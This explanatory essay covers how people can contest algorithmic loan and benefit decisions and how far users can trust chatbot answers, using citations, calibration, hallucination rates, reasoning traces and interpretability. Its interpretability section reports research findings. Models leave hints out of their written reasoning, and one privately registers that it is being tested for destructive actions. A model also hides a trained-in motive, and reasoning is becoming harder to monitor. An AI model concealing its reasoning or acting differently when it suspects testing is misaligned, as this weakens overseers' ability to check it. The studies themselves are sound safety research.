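Suppose 100 people share her true data and 55 of them would repay. That is above the 50% limit, so approving all 100 is epistemically correct, even though 45 of the approvals will turn out normatively wrong. If the model estimates that only 45% would repay and refuses everyone, all 100 refusals are epistemically wrong, but only 55 are normatively wrong.

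An applicant who was refused a loan can seldom prove that she would have repaid it, so she usually has to challenge the lender's estimate or the data behind it. A student flagged for cheating by her school's software is in a better position, because the dispute is about something that has already happened, and her drafts may prove that she didn't cheat.

### Why a strange explanation isn't enough

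People often dispute a decision because the explanation conflicts with their intuition about how such decisions should be made. Freiesleben and colleagues proved that little can be concluded from such a conflict, even when the intuition is right.

Suppose the lender tells the applicant that it would have approved her if she earned £100 more a year. She objects that someone earning £100 more is so similar to her that they should both get the same answer. If she is right, the lender has misjudged one of them, but its mistake could be approving the other person. Some sharp limits are also justified, such as a minimum age of 18 for a loan.

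LIME might show an applicant that asking for a larger loan raises her score. If larger loans are always riskier and LIME's line fits the model closely enough, the model must be wrong about someone similar to her, though perhaps by too little to change any decision. An anchor might show that the model refuses 95% of similar applicants who have missed a payment. Suppose she believes that ten years of repaid loans should always be enough for approval. If she is right, and more than 5% of similar applicants have both a missed payment and ten years of repaid loans, the model wrongly refuses at least one of them, though not necessarily her.

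Almost every model makes mistakes somewhere, so none of this obliges the lender to reverse her refusal. But the result is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because an explanation can help justify a reversal when the applicant adds a fact from outside the model. If the lender says, "Without the missed payment, we would have approved you," she has a strong ground for reversal once she proves that she paid. Huang and Grote also argue that if a counterfactual shows that changing only someone's race would reverse the decision, this may be enough to dispute it as discrimination. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave such ethical grounds aside.

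### Wrong data, missing facts and models that disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues think there are three grounds on which a lender should reverse a decision, and the simplest is wrong data. Removing the other customer's missed payment raises the applicant's estimate to 65%, so the lender should approve her. If the lender had instead recorded her income slightly too low, and correcting it added only 0.05 to the log-odds, the estimate would rise from 45% to 46% and the refusal would stand. The argument assumes that the model is right about people with her corrected data, which a lender can hardly deny while using the same model on everyone else.

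The data may also be correct but leave out something important. Suppose that of 100 people with the same recorded data as the applicant, 45 would repay. Twenty of the 100 have just signed a permanent employment contract, which the model has no field for, and 16 of those 20 would repay. Of the other 80, 29 would. If the applicant shows the lender that she has such a contract, the lender can raise its estimate of her chance of repaying from 45% to 80%.

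| Policy | Good borrowers refused | Bad borrowers approved | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore contracts and refuse all 100 | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| Approve the 20 with contracts | 29 | 4 | 33 |

Freiesleben and colleagues prove more generally that, with the best possible estimates, using more evidence never increases the expected number of normatively wrong decisions. In practice, a lender rarely has figures for people with a particular kind of contract, so the applicant has to argue that her contract matters and a person has to weigh the argument. That person should also remember that applicants submit only evidence that helps them, whereas the theorem assumes that the lender sees the extra fact for everyone, including those it counts against.

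The third ground is disagreement among equally good models, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Rudin argued that because many such models exist, a simple one can probably be found, but applicants can also use their existence to challenge a lender's decision. Suppose the lender trains its model 100 times, with different random starting points and different reasonable settings, and every version passes its accuracy test. Seventy versions refuse the applicant and 30 approve her. Whichever answer is correct, at least 30 versions are wrong about her, so a version picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong.

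Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to report this figure to applicants. They would have the lender draw the versions at random, without looking at the applicant's data, so that it can't pick versions that agree with its decision.

The figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it describes the lender's way of producing models rather than the particular model that refused her. If that refusal was correct, it is still correct when 30 of the 100 versions would have approved her. Full agreement would also prove little, because all 100 versions could have learned the same false pattern, as the pneumonia models did with asthma.

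The reason the versions disagree also matters. If their estimates run from 47% to 52%, she is a borderline case, and a lender that reversed every such refusal would just be lowering its limit. If they run from 20% to 80%, the data provide little information about people like her, and a loan officer who asks for more information may do better than any of the versions.

Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn a decision. Disagreement among models should trigger a review. Wrong data should overturn the decision if correcting the data changes the result. A missing fact falls in between, because someone has to judge how much it matters.

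### Letting applicants question the model

An applicant can't always tell which facts decided her case, and the lender may not send the counterfactual she needs. Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model. Their main example is Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whose rejections led to a discrimination lawsuit over personality tests. Someone like Behm might receive an automatic explanation that a PhD would have got him an interview, which could be true but wouldn't help him in a dispute. With his own queries, he could check whether a better score on the personality test would have been enough. He would still have to show that his condition caused the low score and didn't affect his work.

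The number of useful queries grows quickly with the number of characteristics an applicant wants to test, because a model might give the same answer when she changes only race or only sex but a different one when she changes both. Three characteristics give seven combinations to test, and five give 31. Yet the lender has to limit queries, because enough answers could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. It can reduce this risk by answering only "approve" or "refuse". If it gave exact probabilities from an additive model, each query that changed one input would reveal the difference between two points on that input's curve.

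Many people would also need help choosing what to ask. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan man is at high risk of chronic fatigue. The link between veganism and fatigue makes sense because vegan diets often lack iron, but this man has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. He may not realise that this undermines the prediction. Huang and Grote suggest giving people case workers who know the field, the law and the model, and can ask the right questions.

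Huang and Grote acknowledge several objections. People who learn how a model decides can manipulate what they report, and the well-off are best placed to do so, which could increase inequality. Queries may also reveal trade secrets, and case workers cost money. Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is acceptable.

The risk that applicants will use a lender's answers to game its decisions depends on what they ask. Applicants cannot change their age to get a loan, and the lender can check a disputed payment against bank records. Asking how many credit cards to hold is much more useful for gaming. The lender could therefore allow more queries about protected characteristics and disputed records than about other matters, and reserve case workers for decisions with large consequences, such as mortgages.

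Queries are a poor way to find wrong data, however. If a bank refuses a mortgage because it recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio, the applicant will discover the error only if she happens to ask about that ratio. Huang and Grote recommend showing her the record and asking whether it is correct.

### An appeal route that works

The appeal should therefore start with the data, ideally before the lender decides. The lender lists each value the model will use and where it came from. A space beside each value lets the applicant mark it as wrong, enter the right one and attach proof. If she finds an error only after a refusal, staff check her proof and rerun the model. If the result changes, the lender reverses its decision without asking her to argue further.

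*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that government agencies could use AI to write individual denial letters that name the evidence a person would need to win an appeal. This could save people from collecting documents that make no difference, provided the agency has checked that the evidence named in the letter would count.

Disputes that can't be settled by correcting a value go to a reviewer who took no part in the original decision. The reviewer must be able to accept evidence the model has no field for and reverse the decision without asking permission. It also helps if they study the file and write down a provisional view before seeing the model's score, because the score may influence how they read the evidence.

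The appeal route needs a deadline, because a correct answer can arrive too late to help. Under US rules, health insurers in 2025 had 14 or 15 days to decide most requests to approve treatment in advance, and 72 hours for urgent ones, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*. Those limits apply to the first decision, but a lender could also set two deadlines for appeals, and the shorter one should apply to someone about to lose the house they want to buy.

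Finally, a reviewer has to be able to reconstruct the decision. For each case, the lender should keep:

- the input values as they stood that day, with their sources
- the version of the model, its output and the limit the lender applied
- the explanation it sent
- what each member of staff did, and why

The last item matters because a person may have misused a good score or corrected a bad one. Huang and Grote note that a decision is harder to dispute when a human makes the final choice, because the applicant then has to understand how that person used the model.

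If a supplier built the model, these records will be split between the supplier and the lender. The lender holds the application, the score and staff notes. The supplier usually holds the old versions of the model, the training data and whatever it needs to train alternative versions. Once the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, each will have to keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, but a dispute can easily last longer. The contract should therefore require the supplier to keep every version in working order for as long as an applicant can complain, and to rerun a case within the appeal deadline. The lender should keep its own records rather than rely on the supplier for them, because it still has to answer the applicant if the supplier closes or the contract ends.

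### How often appeals succeed

Some of the best figures on reversals come from prior authorisation, in which a US health insurer decides before a patient receives a treatment whether to cover it. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* covers private insurance plans within Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people over 65. Insurers denied 4.1 million requests that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, up from 7.5% in 2019, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. MedCity News (2026) reported later figures for three types of insurance.

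Social media users can take disputes about posts and suspended accounts to Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body certified under the EU's Digital Services Act (*Transparency Report*, 2026). It received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026 (Euronews, 2026).

| Decisions under appeal | Period | Share overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage denials | 2024 | 80.7%, partly or fully |
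| Medicare Advantage denials | 2025 | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care denials (private plans in the public programme for people on low incomes) | 2025 | 47% |
| Denials by plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace | 2025 | 43% |
| Facebook, Instagram and TikTok decisions, all EU settlement bodies | First half of 2025 | 52% of more than 1,800 |
| Platforms' decisions to leave up posts reported as hate speech, Appeals Centre Europe | April 2025 to March 2026 | 70% of 1,400 |

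None of these figures separates decisions that software made or influenced from the rest, and none comes from lending. They show that appeals can change many decisions, but they don't give the overall error rate. In Medicare Advantage in 2024, patients won about 380,000 of roughly 470,000 appeals, which overturned 9% of all denials. The true error rate is close to 9% if every denial that nobody appealed was correct, and closer to 81% if those denials were wrong as often as the appealed ones. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the rate should be somewhere in between, but it can't be calculated from these figures. Some reversals also follow from new documents, so the insurer may have decided correctly on the information it had.

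Missing records can also produce a reversal. In Appeals Centre Europe's first report, covering November 2024 to August 2025, more than three-quarters of decisions went against the platform. TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* explains that some of these were defaults, in which the Centre ruled for the user because the platform never sent the content. In its next report, which covers the partly overlapping period from April 2025 to March 2026, the Centre found that platforms still failed to provide the content in the vast majority of disputes over suspended accounts. Ruling for the user is fair when a platform withholds its evidence, but it doesn't establish whether the suspension was right. A lender that can't reconstruct why it refused an application could use a milder version of this rule and decide the application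 again from the beginning.

These are all reversals after someone complained. They don't show how often loan officers or doctors depart from a model's output during ordinary work, or how often they approve it without really checking. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* lists automation bias, people's tendency to accept what a computer produces, among the risks of using AI to process cases. Reviewers are especially likely to confirm an output if they have only the score and the data behind it, because nothing in front of them could justify a different answer. They are also more likely to confirm it if they lack time or authority.

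A low reversal rate could mean that a lender's model is good or that its reviewers are careless. The lender can test the reviewers by adding files to their normal work that contain a wrong value that should reverse the decision. If reviewers catch only 10 of 50 such errors, the fact that they upheld other refusals is little evidence that the model was right.

### When explanations discourage appeals

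Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. According to ResponseSource's November 2026 press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, one group read an explanation of how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how likely they would be to appeal.

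| Explanation | Intention to appeal |
|---|---|
| None | 5.26 |
| How the AI worked | 4.46 |
| How it reached its recommendation | 4.33 |

Explanations also raised participants' confidence in the reliability of the process from 2.82 to 4.22. The researchers found that this was mostly because people felt the process was fair, and above all that the court had treated them with respect.

Two other studies make the general effect plausible. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, found in experiments that people considered AI judges less fair than human ones, but that a hearing and a more understandable decision narrowed the gap. Participants were judging imaginary rulings, so their answers can't show how many people would appeal a real one. *The Importance of Perceived Procedural Justice Among Defendants With a Non-Western Background* surveyed defendants in Dutch criminal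 cases. Those who felt that the court had treated them fairly were less inclined to protest against the outcome, although a survey can't prove that fair treatment was the cause.

If the ruling was correct, someone who decides not to appeal saves money and months of worry, and the court has more time for other cases. If it was wrong, they lose the chance to correct it, and the court may never learn of the mistake. The Dublin result doesn't distinguish between these cases. Worryingly, though, a description of how the AI works discouraged appeals almost as much as an account of the recommendation in the person's own case. Such a description would be much the same whether the ruling was right or wrong, so it gives people little help in telling whether theirs was correct.

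Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and half of each group appeals. The lender then makes its refusal letter friendlier, and the share who appeal falls to 40% in both groups. It receives 90 fewer appeals against correct refusals, but also ten fewer from people it wrongly refused. A letter that listed the data on file might instead reduce appeals among the 900 correctly refused and increase them among the 100 wrongly refused, because people could see whether the lender had made a mistake.

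Counting appeals won't show which of these has happened. The lender has to have a reviewer decide again, with the applicants' help, a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed, from before and after it changed the letter. If the share of wrong refusals in the sample rises, the new letter is discouraging valid appeals. Courts have even less evidence. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of how the UK justice system evaluates AI, found no study of what happened to the people whose cases went through an AI-assisted process.

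## Showing users how far to trust a language model's answer

A customer who asks her bank's chatbot about her mortgage mostly wants to know whether the answer is true, whereas an applicant who disputes a refusal wants to know why a model gave her a low score. Suppose the customer owes £180,000 on a fixed-rate mortgage and asks whether she can repay £20,000 early without a charge. The chatbot replies that she can, because the terms allow her to repay 10% of her balance each year. The rule is right, but 10% of her balance is £18,000, so she would pay a charge on the other £2,000.

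Methods for explaining models that use tables, such as LIME and SHAP, are of little help with a language model's answer. They need inputs that keep their meaning when other inputs change, as income does when tenure changes. In a sentence, deleting "not" reverses the meaning of the other words, and deleting ten words at random leaves text that no customer would write. A 300-word message also has about 10⁹⁰ possible combinations of kept and deleted words, far more than SHAP can sample well. Treating each sentence as one input reduces that number, but the explanation then shows only which sentence mattered.

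SHAP also divides a single number among the model's inputs, whereas a chatbot writes a paragraph. A developer could explain the probability that the answer starts with "Yes", but the model might have given the same answer starting with "You can" or "That's fine". LIME worked on the messages about atheism and Christianity because that model only chose between two labels.

A bigger problem is that much of what determines the answer may not be in the input. If the bank's terms are missing from the text the model receives, the 10% rule must come from patterns the model learned in training, perhaps from another bank's website. Changing the customer's question word by word wouldn't reveal this. Even a perfect account of how the model reached "yes" wouldn't show her that the answer was wrong.

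Products give users several signals of how far to trust a language model's answer. Many cite sources, and some state a confidence level or decline to answer. Reasoning models also write out intermediate steps. AI companies have begun to translate a model's internal activity into text, though mainly for their own staff.

### Whether citations support the sentences they follow

A product that provides citations usually searches for relevant pages, adds their text to the user's question and has the model write an answer with links after its claims. A link lets the reader check a claim, but it doesn't prove that the model took the claim from that page or that the page is right. In the mortgage example, a link to the bank's terms would support the 10% rule but wouldn't correct the wrong "yes".

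Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, measured how often the cited page supports the claim at all. They put 303 questions to nine public search and research tools in August 2025, split the answers into separate statements, and had GPT-5 judge whether each listed source supported each statement. The table shows the six configurations they grouped as research tools, including GPT-5's ordinary web search.

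| Tool | Citations that supported their statement | Relevant statements that no listed source supported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| YouChat deep research | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5 web search | 31.4% | 58.9% |

The first column, citation accuracy, covers only the citations that a tool gives. A supplier can therefore quote a respectable figure for answers that mostly have no support, so the second column is more useful to a buyer. A long list of sources does not guarantee a well-supported answer either. YouChat listed an average of 57 sources per answer and left two-thirds of them uncited.

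These figures are rough. When two people repeated 100 of the support judgements, their labels matched GPT-5's only moderately (a correlation of 0.62). About 15% of the links would not open, so the researchers left them out. Some results also look odd. GPT-5 deep research scores exactly 87.5% on three measures, and the paper gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3% in one place and 40.3% in another. All these products have changed since, so the table is a poor guide to which one to buy today. It still shows that a product can cite pages that don't support its claims, and a deployer can repeat the test on its own chatbot.

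An answer can also be one-sided even when its citations are accurate, so a reader who checks every link might find nothing wrong. The questions included 168 on debated subjects, many worded to favour one side, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels. The research tools gave only one side's arguments in 55% to 95% of their answers to these questions.

Suppliers may compute citation accuracy in different ways. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) averages the accuracy of each task, counting a task with no citable statements as zero. If one answer's only citation is correct and another answer has three correct citations out of nine, the average of 100% and 33% is 67%, although only four of the ten citations are correct. A deployer should ask how many citations were checked and how many failed.

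Some research tools divide the work among several AI agents, so one agent may misread a page and another may then accurately cite the first one's notes. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) looks for the source of such mistakes in three open-source systems by sampling roughly 200 sentences from each agent and checking them separately. If a bank's chatbot works this way, testing only the final answer will show that something failed but not which step to repair.

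### What people do with sources and explanations

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people that tested whether sources help people notice wrong answers. Participants answered hard factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot that gave some right answers and some wrong ones. The researchers varied whether each answer came with an explanation, clickable sources, both or neither. The explanations gave details supporting the answer, not an account of how the model had produced it.

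| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong unaided, so people agreed more with Theta's bare answers when those answers were wrong. The effect of adding explanations or sources is more informative. Explanations increased agreement whether Theta was right or wrong, while sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones.

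Most of this benefit probably depends on good sources. The links in the experiment were real and mostly relevant, unlike many of those in the DeepTRACE audit, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't click. Some of that difference may reflect the kind of person who clicks. Links can also reassure people who never open them, since having sources raised people's confidence in their final answers from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale when Theta was wrong.

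Whether to show an explanation beside the sources depends on how often the chatbot is right. Based on the table, sources alone lead to more correct final answers only if the chatbot is right less than about 57% of the time. For a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, adding explanations would raise correct final answers from about 69 to 74 in 100. People would reject about six fewer right answers and accept about one more wrong one. If accepting a wrong answer does more than about seven times as much harm as rejecting a right one, sources alone are still the better choice. These estimates assume that people would treat a more accurate chatbot as they treated Theta, which the experiment didn't test.

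Participants were less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, agreeing with 70% of such answers compared with 83% of wrong answers with consistent explanations. For example, Theta said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil but gave population figures that put the share nearer half. Only three of the 12 wrong answers had self-contradictory explanations, so the exact difference may depend on those three questions. A product could still check its drafts for contradictions and highlight any it finds. Removing a contradiction without correcting the answer would leave users with one less clue that the answer is wrong.

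### Stated confidence and calibration

A product can obtain a confidence level in several ways. It can prompt the model to write a percentage, which the model generates as text like the rest of its answer. It can use the probability the model gave to each word, though this partly measures the choice of wording. It can also submit the same question ten times and count how often the answers agree, but identical answers may all repeat the same mistake.

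A model's stated confidence means little until someone compares it with results. Suppose a bank collects 100 answers that its chatbot gave with 90% confidence, and staff find that 72 are right. The stated confidence is 18 points too high. A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so a calibrated chatbot would have gotten about 90 of those answers right. With only 100 answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 81%, but even 81% is well below the stated 90%.

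The bank can repeat this for each confidence level. If 66 of another 100 answers, all stated at 60% confidence, are right, the gap at that level is six points, and the average gap over the 200 answers is 12 points. The bank should also measure each type of question separately, because a customer asking about a mortgage charge needs to know how often the chatbot is right about charges. Suppose 50 of the answers stated at 90% concern branch opening hours and 50 concern mortgage charges. If 49 of the first group and 23 of the second are right, the overall figure is still 72%, but the chatbot is right 98% of the time on opening hours and 46% on charges.

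Good calibration doesn't necessarily help a user sort right answers from wrong ones. A chatbot that stated 72% for each of those 100 answers would be perfectly calibrated overall, but it would put the same label on answers about opening hours as on answers about charges. The bank could correct its labels using the accuracy it measured for each type of question, but it would have to measure again whenever the supplier changed the model.

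The wording of a model's doubt also affects how far people trust its answers. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), some of the Theta study's researchers had 404 people answer medical questions with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with first-person doubt, as in the paper's title, people agreed with them less often and gave more correct answers themselves. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been chance. Kim and colleagues reviewed several such studies and report that some ways of expressing uncertainty help people rely on a model appropriately and others don't. A deployer therefore has to test its own wording. It should attach that wording only to answers that are more likely to be wrong, because doubt on every answer would make people distrust the right ones as well.

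### When a model should decline to answer

A model can also decline to answer a question. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model either answered wrongly or declined to answer. In late October 2026, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

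The rate is the share of wrong answers among only the questions a model does not answer correctly, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of all its answers are wrong. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, a rate of 59% applies to the other 40 and gives about 24 wrong answers. The table assumes that two models each answer 60 questions correctly, to show the effect of the rate alone. Their real scores may differ.

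| Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share of given answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 60 | 24 | 16 | 29% |
| 4% (Gemini 4 Argon) | 60 | 2 | 38 | 3% |

A user who gets an answer from the first model has more than a one-in-four chance of being misled. The second model's answers are nearly always right, but it leaves 38 of the 100 questions unanswered.

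A lower rate doesn't always mean fewer wrong answers. Out of 100 questions, a model that gets 90 right and has a rate of 59% gives about six wrong answers, while one that gets 30 right and has a rate of 10% gives seven. A model could also reach 0% by declining every question. Buyers should therefore ask for both accuracy and the rate, measured on questions like those their customers ask. The test uses hard questions and doesn't supply the bank's documents, so neither figure predicts how well a chatbot would answer when given the mortgage terms.

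A model's general ability is a poor guide to its hallucination rate. The Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 reported in *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 62 and 60 on Artificial Analysis's general index but had hallucination rates of 59% and 11%. Updates can also move the rate either way. In September, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51%, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. The rate rose to 59% in the next version of Astra, so a bank that tested its chatbot in September would have had to test it again in November.

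### Whether written reasoning reflects what determined the answer

Reasoning models write intermediate steps before giving an answer. Each word a model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so these steps can affect the answer. If the mortgage chatbot first writes that 10% of £180,000 is £18,000, it is much more likely to answer that £20,000 is too much. Customers and staff can check that step without knowing anything about the model. An explanation that the model writes after answering can't have contributed to the answer.

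Written reasoning can still leave out what most influenced the answer, since the model also does much of its computation between words. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favours a particular answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

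Both models are now old, and the test favours critics of written reasoning, because a model can follow a hint without working anything out. A model that must write down the steps to solve a long problem is less able to leave them out. But Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As models improve, their written reasoning may therefore become a worse record of how they reached an answer.

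Most users don't see a model's full reasoning. OpenAI has shown ChatGPT users a summary since it released its first reasoning model in 2024, and in 2025 Google also adopted summaries, as did Anthropic for longer reasoning. But an organisation that runs an open-weight model such as DeepSeek R1 itself can read everything the model writes. A summary is also generated text, and it may omit the step that contains the mistake or make a confused argument look orderly. A deployer should find out whether its product displays the full reasoning or a summary, and label a summary as one.

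People easily mistake the text supporting an answer for an account of how the model reached it. One participant in the Theta experiment complained that one-sentence answers "did not explain how Theta arrived at its conclusion", although the longer explanations didn't do that either. Kim and colleagues add that users can hardly judge whether an explanation reflects how the model actually worked, and that even developers find this extremely difficult. A bank can show a calculation because customers can check it, but it should not present the surrounding text as the reason for the answer.

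### Reading a model's internal activity

To answer a question, a language model computes long lists of numbers called activations. One way to interpret them is to train a simple classifier, called a probe, on activations from examples that people have labelled, such as true and false statements. But the probe may learn to detect something that often accompanies false statements, such as an unusual style. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the field's unsolved problems, because probes detect correlations, and what they detect may not cause the model's output.

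A newer method turns activations into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy receives an activation and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to reproduce the original list of numbers. Training rewards both copies when the reproduction is close. The researchers score the result as

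1 − (error of the reproduction ÷ error of always using the average activation)

A score of 0 means the descriptions are no better than the average, and 1 means the reproduction is perfect. After training, the method scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions carry much of the information in the activations. However, the formula does not measure whether a description is true, so a false phrase can remain if it helps the second copy reproduce the numbers.

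The researchers tested one description by editing it. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a carrot, and the description of its activations suggested that the next line would end in "rabbit". They replaced the rabbit with a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into numbers and added the difference to the model's activations. The new rhyme followed the edit in about half the attempts. This is good evidence that the description captured something the model used, but a method that works about half the time on a simple rhyme is a weak basis for telling a customer why she got a particular answer.

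Such descriptions have been more useful for finding faults. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions kept referring to a user whose first language was Russian, which led staff to training examples with translated questions and untranslated answers. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an automated auditor had to find the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. It succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the descriptions and in less than 3% without them.

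The descriptions also included things missing from the model's written reasoning. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, the descriptions mentioned being tested 16% of the time, while the written reasoning never did. Nobody can check directly whether the descriptions were right, but they mentioned being tested less than 1% of the time in real conversations, as one would expect if the method works.

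The descriptions regularly contain invented details, such as a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right even when the details are wrong, and that a claim is more reliable if it recurs over several neighbouring words. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other means. The method also writes hundreds of words to describe each activation, so running it on every word of every chat would be very expensive.

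In December 2026, Lindsey said that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely, which had proved difficult, and towards safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text was proving feasible, and monitors based on such tools were already running in production, but they were not yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move towards practical problems a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

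A bank that uses a closed model through a supplier can't see the model's activations, but it can ask the supplier what internal monitoring found and how staff confirmed it. Showing customers a reading of the activations would do more harm than good for now, because they couldn't recognise an invented detail in it and might take it for the model's private opinion.

### What to display for each type of question

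The best display depends on what the user can check and how much harm a mistake could do. For the mortgage question, the chatbot should take the balance from the customer's account, have ordinary software work out the 10%, and show the result beside the relevant clause: "You can repay £18,000 this year without a charge. A charge would apply to the other £2,000." The customer can check the rule and the sum in a few seconds, so a confidence percentage would add nothing.

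| Type of question | Display | Leave out |
|---|---|---|
| A rule in the organisation's own documents | The answer, with the exact passage and its date beside it. If no passage supports an answer, decline and offer a member of staff | A link to a whole document; a confidence percentage |
| A calculation, or a fact about the user's account | The recorded values and the sum, computed by ordinary software | A summary of the model's reasoning |
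| A fact from the web | A link after each claim, and a visible mark on any claim that no source supports | Sources that the answer doesn't use |
| A judgement or forecast that no source can settle | How often the system has been right on similar questions, such as "about 7 in 10 in our tests" | The model's own percentage, unless tests show that it is calibrated |
| A debated question | The main arguments on each side, with sources for both | A confident verdict |
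| A question where a wrong answer could cause serious harm | Sources first, a short answer, and a person to contact before acting | Long, persuasive explanations |
| Why the organisation refused an application | The tested reasons from the model that made the decision, and how to appeal | The chatbot's own account of the decision |

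## Giving users controls that change what the system does

A bank customer who doubts a chatbot's answer could ask for a member of staff, stop the chatbot from reading her account, tell it to put charges first, forbid it to move money, or cancel a payment it has set up. Each of these actions changes a different part of the system, and most have an equivalent in a video feed.

| What the control changes | Bank chatbot | Video feed |
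|---|---|---|
| Whether AI is used at all | Speak to a member of staff | See followed accounts only, newest first |
| Which data it uses | Don't read my account | Ignore my viewing history |
| What it aims for | Mention charges first | More cooking, less gambling |
| What it may do | Never move money | Don't play the next video automatically |
| Whether an output stands | Cancel a payment before it leaves | Remove a video |

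People often pick a setting from the wrong row of the table. "Don't use my conversations for training" limits the data used to train future models, so a customer who wants today's chatbot to forget what she told it about her divorce needs the memory setting instead. An appeal against a refused loan belongs in the last row, although it depends more on a reviewer than on a setting.

### Testing whether a control works

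Testing a control means changing the setting, holding everything else fixed and measuring the difference in output. Holding everything else fixed is difficult with a feed, because each video a person watches affects the ones that follow.

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, solved this problem by copying TikTok accounts. They ran an automated account that searched for cooking videos, watched 25 of them, then scrolled through 200 videos in its feed and watched every one about cooking. To copy the account, they replayed its feed history to TikTok's servers from new accounts. In a separate check, copied accounts received about as many cooking videos as the original. The copies then behaved differently over another 200 videos.

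| What the account did with cooking videos | Cooking videos in its feed |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Watched them, then pressed "Not interested" | 4.75% |

The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from that of an account with no interest in cooking, so the button passed the test. Two accounts followed each pattern. This matters because TikTok's feed varies even between identical accounts, and a tester who compares only one account with the setting on and one with it off can mistake that variation for an effect of the setting.

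Kaplan and colleagues then ran 15 longer experiments on cooking, fitness and sports betting. The button worked better than skipping in ten and about equally well in the other five. But the button is hard to find because users have to open the "Share" menu or hold a finger on the video. The remaining 4.75% is also about one video in 21, which might satisfy someone bored with recipes but not someone recovering from an eating disorder.

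A control's effect also has to last. When accounts that had skipped a topic started watching it again, the topic returned in 11 of the 15 experiments. When they had used "Not interested" instead, it returned in five. Whether the topic's return is a fault depends on what the user wants. Someone who has taken up cooking again would want the videos back, while someone trying to give up betting would want the feed to keep betting videos out even after a lapse. A platform could ask users which they want, or let them block a topic until they unblock it.

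These results describe automated accounts at one point in time. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier audits of the platform reproduced poorly and quickly went out of date, so a test of a control needs repeating after the platform changes its system.

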